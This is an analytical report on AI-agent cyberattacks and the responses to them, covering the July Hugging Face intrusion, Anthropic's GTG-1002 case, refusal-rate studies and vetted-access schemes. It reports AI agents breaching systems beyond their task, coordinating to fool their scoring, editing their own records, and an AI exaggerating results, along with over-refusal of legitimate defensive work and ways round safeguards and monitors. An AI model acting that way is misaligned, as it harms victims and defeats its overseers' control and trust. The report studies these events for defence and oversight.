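Because the agents in the July intrusion used familiar methods, McKerchar recommends three long-established measures. Defenders should block the methods that exploits commonly use instead of only rushing to fix individual flaws, because the same block can stop an attack on a flaw nobody has found yet. They should also protect credentials as carefully as they protect machines, and reduce the number of routes from the internet to sensitive systems. All three measures work against people as well as agents, so defenders don't have to know which is attacking.

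McKerchar also says that the July attack was noisy and that existing detection tools caught it. This overstates how well the tools worked, since the agents kept working for almost two days after they got in. He expects agents to find stealth difficult, because there is no public collection of stealthy techniques to learn from and their training doesn't reward them for avoiding detection. This may be true of current models, but it could change quickly, because a developer or a well-funded attacker could build a test network with working alarms and reward an agent for not setting them off.

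For *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) interviewed several experts who favour familiar controls. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the recent incidents seriously but thinks businesses should concentrate on strengthening their systems. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the American cybersecurity agency CISA, wants the companies that run agents to monitor them and restrict their permissions, even if this makes the agents slower and less capable. Anthropic's chief executive has predicted that a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, who used to lead Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because it lacked an explanation of how the agents would spread or escape the police.

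These experts were mostly arguing against predictions of catastrophe, so they only indirectly support the view that ordinary controls are better than AI defenders. Even if no swarm ever takes over the internet, a hospital can suffer an attack that its staff are too slow to stop.

AISI's tests compare weak and strong defences more directly. Mythos Preview, the first model to take over AISI's undefended network, struggled against a hardened network with an active defence, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the hardening and how much from the active defence.

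Newer models have also narrowed the gap, although both models in AISI's December results still failed against the hardest of its better-secured networks. Ordinary controls therefore still make attacks harder, but controls that are sufficient this year may not stop next year's models.

Tests of AI defenders also provide some evidence that ordinary security controls help. Strong passwords and login limits protected one network even though its AI defender never detected the attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 lost control of another network because it had left a single factory password in place.

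OpenAI agrees that least privilege, separation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever". It recommends several independent controls for each purpose, so that an attacker has to defeat them all. The two sides therefore disagree more about which measures to take first than about which ones work.

Security specialists have told organisations to do the basics for decades, but many still don't. Even Hugging Face, a technology company with capable engineers, had a credential with far too many rights. Networks change constantly, and someone has to notice each time a change opens a gap. OpenAI suggests that organisations use their own AI agents to attack their systems continuously and check that the protections still hold. AI systems can also write patches, as the DARPA contest showed. In the tests of AI defenders, much of the success came from firewall rules that the model added before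 the attacker had made progress.

Using AI for upkeep also avoids some of the risks of using it for containment. If a model proposes a fix and a person tests and installs it, a mistake is less likely to shut down a hospital overnight. The model also needs fewer permissions and can do most of its work on material that no attacker has touched. Outside software is an exception, since Friendly Fire worked against agents that were reviewing it. A defender with a small budget should probably start with AI-assisted upkeep and conventional blocking, and add a containment agent only if it has nobody to respond at night and can restrict the agent's actions.

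### Companies that sell the remedy

Developers can profit from advising people to buy AI protection. After its own agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI called for more use of AI in defence, and it sells models that can do this work. Bomey and Sabin list Microsoft, Cisco, Google and CrowdStrike among the companies that have introduced AI models for cybersecurity. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI, has announced a free platform for monitoring and quarantining AI agents. The platform may still benefit Nvidia, because each agent that watches another uses additional computing power. Bomey and Sabin quote Brad Gastwirth, a market researcher, who calls this a workload "that did not previously exist".

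This conflict of interest could lead a developer to exaggerate the threat, recommend expensive AI where a cheaper control would do, or neglect its own safeguards because each new attack brings in customers. The evidence is much stronger for some of these harms than for others.

Warnings about AI attacks are easy to suspect of exaggeration. A speaker at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, said that "nobody's ever lost money by predicting the cyber apocalypse". The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, suggested in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that OpenAI's account of the intrusion looked like promotion for its model. But the alliance accepted that the danger was real and called AI-assisted defence a basic condition for small businesses. It also wants Europe to build its own AI, which could bring the alliance's members business.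 Several people who recommend ordinary controls, including those at Sophos and SentinelOne, also have something to sell.

There is less reason to think that developers welcome attacks by their own models. The July intrusion brought OpenAI a subpoena and a lot of bad publicity. It also halted all training and use of the research model responsible and of the models derived from it. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that OpenAI said it would tighten its controls on future tests even if this slowed its research. These consequences probably outweigh any extra sales of defensive products. Even a developer that doesn't want an attack could underinvest in safety, because its customers and other victims would bear much of the damage.

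The most likely harm is biased advice about which defences to buy. OpenAI's recommendations include many controls that it doesn't sell, which counts in its favour, but it also used the incident to vouch for its own products. It reported that the software and instructions it normally uses with ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the ExploitGym test. It also tested its auto-review system, which uses a model to check an agent's actions, on records from the incident. It found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

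OpenAI made both measurements itself, after it knew what the agents had done. The auto-review result also doesn't show how often the system would have interrupted harmless work. Friendly Fire succeeded against OpenAI's coding agent in a mode also called auto-review. The two findings are compatible, because a reviewing model may recognise an agent that oversteps its task but miss one that an attacker has deceived. A customer who had read only OpenAI's account would have learned only about the success.

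## Evidence that only the model's developer holds

OpenAI could test its auto-review system on the July agents because it had records of what they had read, written and done. Hugging Face had only its own telemetry and the logs it recovered from the agents' base at Modal. When a hosted model attacks, the developer's records can help show who is behind the attack, what they want and who else they are targeting. The victim benefits only if the developer looks for this evidence and shares it.

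### What each side can see

| | Victim's records | Developer's records |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Commands, traffic and stolen credentials on the victim's own systems | Commands the model wrote and results it received, for every target |
| Identity | Network addresses and tools, which may be rented, stolen or widely shared | Account details, prompts and hours of use |
| Purpose | Whatever the actions suggest | Prompts and the model's reasoning text |
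| Other victims | Usually nothing | Other targets of the same accounts |
| Main gaps | Preparation elsewhere, and which model took part | Work by people, ordinary software or other companies' models |

Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is what a model writes to itself while working through a problem. It can omit or misstate the model's reasons, but a plan often appears there before the model acts on it.

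eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* summarises what Hugging Face could tell in July. An agent framework had carried out thousands of actions from many short-lived sandboxes, using public services to control the attack. Hugging Face did not know which model was involved or whether it was hosted or open-weight. This sounds like a single system that somebody had built for attacks. OpenAI's records showed hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately but had found each other on a message board.

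The records also helped explain the agents' motive. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that the agents were after test solutions. Outside investigators who later read the agents' reasoning concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Both motives threaten customers less than espionage or extortion would, but a victim that sees only stolen credentials has to prepare for those too.

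The developer has an advantage in attributing an attack because it knows which model took part, but it may not know who was using the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, apparently linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole the keys that a company's software used to reach an AI model. They used one of these keys to attack other organisations for about three weeks, so the name on the account was a victim's.

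The developer can also warn organisations that have noticed nothing. The same report describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices. A hotel guest shown a fake update would have had little chance of connecting it with an attack on a defence ministry, but Anthropic could see both in the group's use of Claude.

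After a model developer closes an attacker's account, the attacker can still get into the victim's network with stolen passwords and any hidden accounts. The victim can disable those, but it can't stop the attacker from using the model against somebody else. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, but they kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until July 19.

### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

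In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

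The group's operators chose the targets. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude and combined the results. Most of the hacking tools were free and widely available.

Claude mapped a target's systems, looked for flaws and wrote programs to exploit them. A person then had to approve the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected credentials, tested where they worked and searched databases for valuable information. People also approved using stolen credentials to move further into a network and decided which data to take.

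Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on patterns of activity and on the volume and pace of requests, which peaked at several per second. In one example from its report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, while a person spent five to twenty minutes.

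Measured by time, people therefore did about 1% to 14% of the work in these examples. That roughly fits Anthropic's estimate, but the company did not explain how it calculated its figure. The estimate also leaves out the work of building the software that ran the campaign. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people built this software and that this was the hardest part. He thought the same campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

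The cover story worked for a while, but the attack went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection. The company did not say how long the campaign had run by then. Over the next ten days, its investigators determined the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with authorities. Anthropic also improved its classifiers and began developing ways to detect such attacks earlier.

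Anthropic's notifications to victims may have mattered as much as its bans. In the database example, Claude created a hidden account that would let the attackers return. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions. Those teams could have continued without Claude, and a victim Anthropic hadn't notified might not have known to look for them.

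Anthropic could see only how Claude was used, so its records left some questions about the attacks unanswered. During the attacks, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. When a model reports a successful break-in, its developer may therefore need the victim to confirm it.

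Anthropic's team also used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence. This was probably the only practical way to read so much data quickly, but Claude had exaggerated its successes during the attack and could make similar mistakes when investigating it. The company did not describe how it checked Claude's analysis.

### What outsiders could check

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can search for in their own records. He also thought existing tools could already do and detect what the report described. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to publish them.

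Private sharing can be justified, since attackers read public reports too and can abandon an address once they know defenders are looking for it. But it leaves out organisations without the right connections and prevents most independent researchers from checking the account. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign, but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had speeded up, how often people had to intervene or how reliable Claude's work had been.

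The attribution to China was also hard to check. SC Media noted that Anthropic had expressed high confidence in its report without explaining its method, and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the conclusion at the time. Klein later gave some reasons. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. It worked mostly from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was more evidence he could not reveal.

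Working hours are weak evidence because they are easy to fake. The overlap with earlier hackers could be much stronger evidence, but outsiders would need to see it to judge it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that a Chinese state group would use an American company's model when it could use a private one and avoid notice. She suggested the group might have wanted the US government to see what it could do. The group may instead have found Claude more capable or convenient.

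None of this gives much reason to think that Anthropic invented the campaign. The report was embarrassing in some ways, since a fairly simple lie had worked on Claude. But Anthropic also had an interest in presenting the attack as historic and its response as effective, and it chose what to publish. The basic claim that a group used Claude to attack many organisations is more convincing than the claims about exactly how much of the work Claude did or who sponsored the campaign.

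Anthropic's September 2026 report is easier to compare with other evidence. Its account of the Russian group names the malicious programs and includes a section on indicators of compromise. Microsoft had described how the group attacked hotel guests two months before the report. Microsoft protects victims and Anthropic provides the model the attackers used, so each company's account of the operation helps to check the other's.

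### When the developer doesn't look

Anthropic found GTG-1002 by monitoring its own service. In July 2026, OpenAI recognised its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion only after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion, although OpenAI already had the necessary records.

A victim could make such a search easier by telling developers which credentials the intruder stole. A stolen credential is a much more specific search term than "Hugging Face", which would bring up a huge amount of innocent activity in an AI company's records because AI agents use the site all the time. The victim could send a fingerprint of the credential, so that the developer could look for a match without receiving a working key.

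Once OpenAI knew, it could take steps that Hugging Face could not. It removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and blocked ExploitGym from running. OpenAI believed it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, but it found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. Even a developer with full control of its machines may need more than a week to find everything it must shut down.

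By 28 July, OpenAI had also identified four accounts, each on a different outside service, that the agents had entered during the incident using publicly exposed credentials. The agents had used one to relay attacks and another to store data. They had only read the other two, whose owners might never have noticed. OpenAI was notifying the services' owners and had found a few more accounts that agents had accessed during other tests.

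### OpenAI's claim about its monitoring

OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI to monitor its agents' reasoning and actions. It says its current system would have detected "the initial relevant activity" and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI already had such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the intrusion.

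The claim is plausible. The new message board appeared on the evening of 8 July, and the first secrets leaked from Hugging Face early on 11 July, so there was time to raise an alarm. One agent even wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". A monitor that could read this and had been told the agents were supposed to be isolated should have flagged it.

But OpenAI acknowledges that it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour, so success on the July records is little evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar incident. To test the claim properly, someone outside OpenAI would need an unchanging version of the monitor and the agents' records in the order they were produced. Establishing that order takes some work, because the records that OpenAI gave outside investigators had no timestamps for individual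 actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available, so they had to estimate them.

The tester would also need records of other incidents that OpenAI had not used to improve the monitor, and records of ordinary tests to measure how often the monitor raises false alarms. ExploitGym launched tens of thousands of agents in July whose assigned job was hacking, so the monitor would have to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents, the staff would have to handle 200 false alarms.

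Finally, the tester would have to find out how people respond to an alert. In June, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to agents using a message board and let the test continue. The company now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity that triggered it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on software that stops a test if nobody responds. A drill with a realistic alert on a Saturday night would show whether these rules work better than relying on responders' judgement, which failed in June.

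### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records of the July agents. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three found in six days at OpenAI's offices.

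About 1,200 agents used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many joined to help the group learn how to cheat, even though they recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task.

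The agents were also more organised than Hugging Face could have seen from its logs. During its active periods, one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board. It appointed recruiters, which persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that might ruin their chances of passing. The group could learn from these experiments even when the agent that ran them failed.

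Many agents stopped at the same time around the start of 12 July, including all the main coordinators of the attack that the researchers had identified. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they did not know why. Some agents had also altered parts of their own records, but the researchers found only small, obvious tests of this.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. At first the researchers had records for about 285 agents, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice and supplied almost 1,200 records, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their records covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

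Letting the researchers pick the messages is a good way to check whether a developer has left something out, because OpenAI could not have known which ones they would pick. Evidence could still be missing, since the list of messages also came from OpenAI.

The outside researchers needed AI to read all this, and OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking initially interfered with the analysis, as Anthropic's apparently had at Hugging Face, until OpenAI switched them off. The researchers depended on OpenAI for both the evidence and the AI they used to analyse it.

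GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The model's summary did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked another copy of the model to review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

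The researchers saw no sign that the model was lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer might have been less sympathetic. OpenAI probably would not have wanted to send its secret records to a competitor, but investigators could run an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines.

### Who set the terms

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions about the agents and the test. Almost all the records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the May warnings, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its response. It also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

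The outside researchers couldn't run the research model that had done most of the work. OpenAI told them that it had cut off its own researchers' access to the model too. The outside researchers couldn't search the company's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers at some length.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments.

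Critics objected that a report produced on these terms was not independent. OpenAI chose the questions, could cut the text and could decide whether to invite the same people again, yet it got the good publicity of an outside investigation. Some also thought three people and six days were far too few for an incident of this size.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. However, they acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, praise OpenAI for sharing more data when they asked, and regard the investigation as an excellent precedent.

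The published report is detailed and unflattering enough to suggest that OpenAI did not use its powers to hide what the agents had done. It also contains much more of the agents' reasoning than OpenAI's own technical report. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the technical report for including almost none, although OpenAI quoted some in a separate summary. The investigation is therefore good evidence about the agents, but it provides hardly any about OpenAI's own conduct, which a regulator or a victim considering a lawsuit would most want to know about.

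### Proposals for compulsory investigation

As Platformer points out, OpenAI did not have to publish so much or give outsiders access. Another developer could refuse to do either. In late July, METR proposed a more regular process, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Developers would systematically log incidents in which their agents misbehaved and investigate the most serious ones in depth, trying to establish what motivated the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out the investigations or at least review them.

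One critic of the July arrangement suggested that the law could force developers to accept outside investigators once an incident passes a set level of severity. The critic modeled the investigators' access and editorial independence on those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. An airline can't choose which days of a flight's history the board examines or edit the board's findings. Investigators of AI incidents with similar independence could have traced the July case back to the warnings in May and forward to the attack on OpenAI.

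A legal duty would also address the researchers' worry about discouraging invitations, because a developer could no longer avoid scrutiny by inviting no one. But it might give developers a reason to keep fewer records, so the law would need to specify which records they must keep and for how long. Protecting trade secrets and the private data of customers and victims would also be difficult, but investigators can do it by keeping some evidence confidential, without letting the developer choose the questions.

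The rules would have to cover models that only their developer can use, because it makes no difference to a victim whether the model that broke in was on sale. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the July breach.

Investigations also take time, and a victim needs some answers within hours. A sensible law would therefore require developers to warn affected organisations and hand over the relevant credentials and addresses at once, but allow months for the investigation into causes.

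### Attacks with open-weight models

None of these proposals would help much when an attacker runs an open-weight model on its own machines. The developer receives no prompts, reasoning or account details, so it has nothing to give investigators and can't warn other victims. A state group that follows Saade's reasoning and avoids American services would leave no such records with a company like Anthropic.

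Public cases probably give a distorted picture of AI-agent attacks, because developers can report only the misuse that they detect on their own services. As open-weight models approach the abilities of hosted ones, careful attackers have less reason to risk detection on a hosted model. A fall in reported cases might therefore mean only that attackers have moved to open-weight models.

An attacker who rents a computer to run the model still leaves billing and network records with the machine's owner, who may also have kept some of the model's output. Attackers also leave evidence by mistake. Google's analysts learned about exploit_agent partly from data on the attackers' server, and Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs from a machine they had taken over. Defenders can't count on finding such evidence, so they need to keep their own detailed telemetry and store copies where an intruder can't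 delete them.

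## Losing access to a defensive model, and running one's own

Even with good telemetry, a defender needs a way to analyze it, and a hosted model can become unavailable when the defender needs it. Its safeguards may block the work, its developer may suspend the account, or a government may order the developer to withdraw the model. Hugging Face ran into refusals while investigating the July intrusion. A month earlier, Anthropic had switched off its two newest models for all customers worldwide in response to a US government order.

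### Why safeguards refuse defenders

Attackers and investigators handle the same commands and malware. An analyst who asks how a malicious program survives a restart needs much the same answer as someone writing one. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come in the same words from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or an attacker who wants to use them.

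Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often this ambiguity hurts defenders. They used 2,390 requests that student teams had written while defending live systems against professional attackers in an American competition, so every request was legitimate. Three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, including 43.8% of those about hardening a system, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 18.9% of those about responding to an incident. They refused none of the requests about reading logs.

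The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which the students claimed permission by mentioning their defensive role or the competition, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these claims from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the claims seem to have caused most of the difference. The models refused 50% of requests with both an alarming word and a claim of permission, but there were few such requests, since the overall figures imply that only about 5% of all requests contained alarming words.

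The three models date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague advice as a refusal, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current models refuse. They still help explain why refusals are hard to avoid. A model that trusts claims of permission is easy to fool, as the GTG-1002 group showed when it told Claude it was doing defensive testing.

Campbell and colleagues want models to take a user's authority into account. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes ignoring stated intent and judging the technical content. A developer would weigh how much an answer contributes to an attack, how dangerous and complex the action is, how much the answer helps defenders, and how often legitimate users need it. This should settle many easy cases, such as a request to explain a command found in a log.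 It helps less with requests for a working exploit, which a defender may need to test a fix and an attacker can use immediately. To decide those requests, the developer has to know who is asking, which it can't learn from the conversation.

Developers also block some requests that they believe are harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". If the classifiers also block requests that are only slightly suspicious, someone who finds a small gap in them will probably still not get anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin for Claude Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

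A large safety margin mostly affects innocent users. Suppose one security request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and the classifiers block 99% of attackers' requests and 5% of legitimate ones. About 98% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. The developer may still be right to block them if a single successful attack would do enough damage, but its caution mostly hinders defenders.

Fable 5 passes a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and notifies the user. This is better than a refusal alone, provided the weaker model helps. At Hugging Face, both models apparently refused. A person can then rephrase the request or try another model, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an AI agent may skip the step and report that it has finished the job.

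### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, its vetted-access scheme, in February 2026. Individuals submit a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes, according to Willison (2026). Organisations describe their business and how they intend to use the models, and the person applying must also pass an ID check. From June, members using the most permissive models also needed a phishing-resistant login method.

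By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access to GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for a working exploit of a published flaw, which a defender might use to check that a fix works. With ordinary access, the model refused and offered safer help, such as a program that looks for vulnerable versions of the software. For vetted users, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

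The other request was to run the exploit against a live machine on the internet, which the version for vetted users declined to do. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, built the attack and tried it on a test server. OpenAI had trained this model mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. A defender who switched to it would therefore get fewer refusals but not necessarily better analysis.

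The middle level of access is enough for most work on an incident. It covers analysing malware, reverse-engineering compiled programs, writing detection rules and checking fixes, while the safeguards still block stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. If Hugging Face had had this access before July, it might not have needed to change models, but it would still have had to send the attackers' data to OpenAI.

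In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers of a programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol with weaker cybersecurity safeguards, and OpenAI recommends it as the starting point for most defenders, CyberScoop reported. The Hacker News (2026) lists incident response and investigations among the Blue tier's uses. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained more specifically to find and exploit flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face. A defender on the Blue tier may therefore use it to investigate an attack by another copy of the same model.

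The terms of OpenAI's Trusted Access let a member organisation use the models only for authorised defensive work by its own staff, and forbid it to share or sell access without written consent. OpenAI can suspend a member "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. The member must also cover other people's claims if someone uses its approved credentials in breach of the terms, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. Government bodies are exempt if the law prevents them from agreeing to this.

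An intruder may steal the approved credentials, and these terms, as written, make the victim responsible for whatever the intruder does with them. The misuse could also prompt OpenAI to suspend the account while the victim is still using it to investigate. A member should therefore keep these credentials away from the network it uses them to protect.

Members may also get less access if OpenAI can't see what they are doing. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.4-Cyber, a Locked-Down AI Model for Cyber Defense* reports that the more permissive models may have extra limits for customers whose data OpenAI does not keep, and on some other companies' platforms. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get around the safeguards. Both policies make sense, since a developer that loosens its safeguards has to rely more on monitoring. But a hospital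 investigating a break-in may have patient records and working passwords in its logs, and a stricter duty to keep them secret makes it less likely to get the model it needs.

### Project Glasswing and the defenders left out

Anthropic has been more selective. In April 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* put the number of organisations at about 40, while OpenAI was planning to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. By June, 200 institutions in 15 countries had received Mythos Preview, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances*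 (2026).

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its next-generation model. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Claude Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, to everyone. In September it again released the new version of Fable, 5.1, generally and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

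Limiting access to a small group makes users easier to monitor and leaves fewer people who can leak or misuse the access. But it also lets the developer decide whose networks matter most. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI offers broader access at the lower levels, but it too chooses who gets its most permissive models.

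*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects less to the access tiers than to the lack of accountability for them. It asks who sets the tiers, what published criteria they follow, and what an applicant can do after a rejection. Some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have received. Without published criteria, a hospital can't tell whether it has a realistic chance of getting access or should spend its money on something else.

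The members OpenAI has named include US Bank and the security company Zscaler. Large organisations like these have staff who can complete the application, judge the legal terms and use the model well. A town council or small clinic would more likely benefit through a security company that belongs to the scheme. The company's staff could presumably investigate on the clinic's behalf, but the clinic's own staff could use the company's access only if OpenAI agreed.

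An organisation already under attack may be too late to apply for access to a defensive model. In April, OpenAI said that admitting new users would take time because it had to review them, and its application form lists no emergency route. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the scheme in July, but only after the attack had ended and OpenAI had learned that its own agents were responsible. Even a one-day review would have been too slow to stop those agents from gaining administrative access, though the model could still have helped with the investigation.

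An attacker could abuse an emergency route by posing as a victim who urgently needs access. A national cybersecurity agency could reduce this risk by confirming to the developer that an attack was under way. It is simpler for the defender to sign a contract beforehand with an incident-response company that already has vetted access, so that the developer doesn't have to vet the defender during an attack.

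### The June 2026 directive

A vetted defender can still lose access if a government stops the developer from serving the model. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told the company by letter that it needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

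Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so American customers lost access too, although the order did not cover them. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

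The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described this as making a cyber weapon operable and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that the researchers had essentially asked Fable to read some code and repair it.

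Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order did little to keep the demonstrated ability from attackers, who could have used an older model or a Chinese one.

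The legal basis was also disputed. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal framework plausible on its face but noted that this was the first time the US government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Customers send queries to Anthropic's servers and receive answers, but the model's weights stay on those servers.

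The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the existing law did not cover it. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to all foreigners, including those from allied countries. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

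Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to certain trusted partners, which were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic's foreign Glasswing partners did not get Mythos 5 immediately after the controls ended, because Anthropic was still working with the government on their access.

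Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Some defenders therefore get more refusals than they did before the dispute.

### What allied governments concluded

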